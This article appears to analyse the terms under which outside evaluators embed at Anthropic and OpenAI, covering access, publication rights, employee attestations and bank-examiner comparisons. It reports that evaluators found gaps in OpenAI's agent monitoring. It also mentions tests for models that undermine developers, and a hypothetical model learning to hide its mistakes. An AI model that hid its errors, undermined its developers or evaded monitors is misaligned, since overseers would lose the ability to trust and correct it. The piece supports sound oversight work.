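| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR may question in public | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | No prior approval | Apollo: two reports, with restrictions on what staff say. Transluce: nothing on models used only internally |
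| Payment | No fee reported | No fees reported |

METR's standard policy is not to take payment for independent assessments, but it accepts free use of the models. It used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face inquiry.

Anthropic gives METR more freedom than its other outside evaluators. It is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, and SecureBio, which is in the lowest, needs permission to publish. SecureBio is a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

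METR's work at OpenAI is much narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this work is "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.

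Goodfire's arrangement looks the least like an outside inspection. ITPro reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Good technical help could make OpenAI's models safer even if the public learns little about the company.

### Has Altman kept his pledge?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, which he considered key to verifying that labs follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". That would ordinarily mean roughly the same access to tools, documents and staff as an employee doing similar work. In October METR similarly said that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

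OpenAI's November terms don't meet this standard. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack. An OpenAI safety researcher would struggle to do her job if she could speak only to approved colleagues and never saw their messages. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluation team.

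Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said that during his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni has reason to resent the company, but Reuters separately reported difficult negotiations between evaluators and labs.

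OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These points are reasonable for a first attempt, and companies do have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic has secrets too, though, and it had agreed to broader access a month earlier.

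thezvi notices that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, and worries that the company is quietly replacing the stronger promise with the weaker one. It may just be treating the agreements as a pilot. A researcher who tracks promises should enter this one as partly kept, and check it again when Apollo's four months are over.

### What staff tell Apollo

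Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

A sensible reason for this rule is that a company should have a chance to correct employees' errors. An employee may misremember a meeting or repeat an unchecked story, as Ilya Sutskever did in his memo about Altman, and readers would trust the remark more if it appeared in an evaluator's report. But OpenAI can also keep a true statement out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

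Suppose a safety researcher tells Apollo that in March she asked OpenAI to stop a training run because the model was learning to hide its mistakes. A vice-president understood her objection but let the run continue. Apollo wants to publish the finding that the safety team was overruled.

OpenAI could attest to this, and perhaps explain why the vice-president thought the evidence was weak. Its attestation would be excellent evidence, because the company would be confirming something that embarrassed it. But its lawyers would probably advise against it while California is suing the company over its safety culture.

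Apollo could instead try to establish the finding from records. Its access includes monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and records of interventions in training. These might show, for example, that a monitor flagged the behaviour on 3 March and that the run continued unchanged until 20 March. Apollo could then publish something close to the original claim without quoting anyone, unless OpenAI redacted the evidence as confidential. But the records might not show that anyone asked to stop the run, or who refused. That exchange may exist only on Slack, which Apollo can't read. A second employee's account might not count as independent, because it would also come from a conversation with staff.

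If both routes failed, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to a statement. A refusal is weaker evidence for a claim the more often OpenAI would refuse even if the claim were false. Suppose OpenAI would decline 95 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 70 per cent if it were false, because its lawyers dislike formal statements. A reader who started at even odds should then think the claim is about 58 per cent likely to be true. If OpenAI would decline only 30 per cent of the time when the claim was false, she should think it 76 per cent likely.

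Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined, and the general subject of each. One refusal out of 40 would be suspicious, while 35 out of 40 would suggest that the company refuses almost everything. The subjects would show whether OpenAI had confirmed the flattering statements and declined the others. Readers would learn much more from "OpenAI declined to confirm how it responded to an internal warning" than from "OpenAI declined one request."

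The rule also creates a risk for the researcher being interviewed. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and OpenAI knows whom it has approved for interviews. If Apollo asks about a meeting that only one of them attended, OpenAI can easily work out who talked. Apollo could wait until several people had discussed the subject, or describe the meeting vaguely, but a vague statement is harder to confirm. After OpenAI dismissed three people in a dispute over outside contacts, cautious employees may decide to discuss only code.

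METR should find it easier to publish such a finding about Anthropic, because it doesn't need approval to report on safety practices. Anthropic can still redact legally privileged information, which could be an obstacle because companies often claim privilege for discussions that involved their lawyers. METR could say that it disagreed with such a redaction, but not what the redacted passage said. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff. Encouraging staff to talk helps, but a nervous employee may care more about whether her manager will hear what she said.

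### Models or organisations?

The four evaluators at OpenAI will mostly study models and safeguards. Apollo is testing whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed attempts to do so, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind those attempts. Apollo can do all of this without finding out whether managers listen to the safety team. thezvi complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

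That is broadly right, with two possible exceptions. Apollo's idea of a training assessment includes how a developer responded to warning signs, which the intervention records may show. Transluce's planned second assessment would cover how test results influence model release decisions. If Transluce can compare the dates of results and decisions, it may learn more than any of the other three evaluators about whether OpenAI's managers follow safety advice. So far, OpenAI has only said it intends to hold that assessment.

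METR has a broader remit at Anthropic, covering safety practices and risk management as well as models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR could therefore ask what share of computing power goes to safety research, how often the responsible executives reject advice, and whether staff use the channels for raising concerns. But METR's researchers are mainly technical and may prefer questions they can answer with an experiment.

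METR's earlier work shows that such a team can find flaws in a lab's evidence, but tends to study the effects of AI rather than relations between the lab's teams. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research, and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use. METR faulted the survey, as a social scientist would, for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in giving well-calibrated answers.

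The review also had a gap that outsiders could easily miss. According to a note in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The review was honest and critical, but it left out Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic's staff were already using.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators start with how internal agents are monitored, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. Even these technical subjects raise questions about the organisation. To assess monitoring, an evaluator has to ask who reviews an alarm, who hears about it next and whether anything changes. At Anthropic, for instance, people read only a tiny fraction of the agent records that automated monitors flag. An embedded evaluator could look at which records they chose to read and follow the worst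 of those through to a decision.

The paper also describes methods that would suit a study of team dynamics, such as interviewing staff, attending meetings and reading internal messages. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell a visitor about concerns they have not raised with managers. They list this as a risk for the company, because staff might reveal confidential information, but it is also one of the best reasons to visit for anyone studying whether a safety team has real authority.

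They also want a named senior employee to answer for the lab's response to each assessment. Serious problems would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the lab would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. Outsiders would then have a dated record of warnings and responses. The warnings would come from evaluators, whom a lab may treat more carefully than its own staff, but outsiders could still follow these exchanges more easily than most internal disputes.

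A lab that wanted to learn about its safety culture could add a sociologist or an experienced accident investigator to the evaluation team. Diane Vaughan needed years with NASA's records to understand the decision to launch Challenger. Someone with her training and access to a lab's internal systems could start studying its decisions before any accident.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison makes the idea less strange, because banks also have trade secrets, confidential customer data and staff who would rather not be interrupted, and they have adapted to having examiners on site. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to relevant systems.

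Under the American banking law that Charnock and colleagues cite, however, bank examiners can look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose which employees they speak to or make them leave. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and no law requires them to keep any. METR is freer than a bank examiner in one respect, because it can publish its findings, while American bank examination reports are normally confidential.

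Legal powers don't guarantee results either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had seen many of the problems but did not get them fixed quickly enough. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem at a lab has fewer ways than a bank examiner to get it fixed, so publication and access to the board matter even more.

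In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Large banks get bigger audit teams, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. By contrast, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted on the same page, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

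They may both be right. A small team can find specific faults, as one METR employee did in three weeks at Anthropic, but it is much less able to show that there are no others. Suppose a lab made 200 safety decisions in a year and managers overruled the safety team in 10 of them. Evaluators who examined 10 decisions at random would have a 59 per cent chance of finding no such case. If the lab helped to choose the 10, finding no case would be even weaker evidence that there were none.

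More evaluators would help, but they are scarce, and Charnock and colleagues warn that embedded work may take them away from other tests. An easier improvement would be to let evaluators choose some decisions to study at random from a complete list, without telling the lab in advance. Six evaluators who can study any decision may learn more about a safety team than 30 who can study only the decisions the lab shows them.

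### Dependence on the host

An evaluator who offends a lab may lose access to it. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies. Their concern that the report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their judgements about drafting, editing and redaction, though they still stood by their conclusions. They were right to disclose this, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without this concern.

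METR's criticism of Anthropic is evidence that such dependence need not stop an evaluator from criticising a lab. METR published an unfavourable review in May, and in October Anthropic gave it the best access that any evaluator is known to have. One case can't show how labs usually react, and Anthropic may have expected a critic to make its arrangement more credible. OpenAI also signed an agreement with METR, though a narrow agreement, after an embarrassing report.

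Money seems to be a smaller problem for METR than access. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and the $400,000 of free model use at OpenAI was worth little more than half a per cent of that. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Goodfire's incentives may be more complicated. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to a lab has reason to stay on good terms with that lab.

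Some contracts could make the published evidence misleading even if every evaluator were honest. Charnock and colleagues mention that labs could be allowed to withdraw from an assessment before publication. That might persuade a reluctant lab to take part, but outsiders would then see mostly the assessments that had gone well. Under such a contract, the lab should at least have to announce each assessment when it begins, so that people notice if no report appears.

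### What they have published so far

By late November 2026, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but no separate report from its embedded team. Apollo's four-month pilot was too recent to have produced a report.

The most relevant new publication came from a different visit to OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to test the company's monitoring of its internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the company-issued devices they used never left the premises.

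METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future assessments. The summary shows that the monitoring had gaps, but not whether anyone on OpenAI's safety team had already pointed them out.
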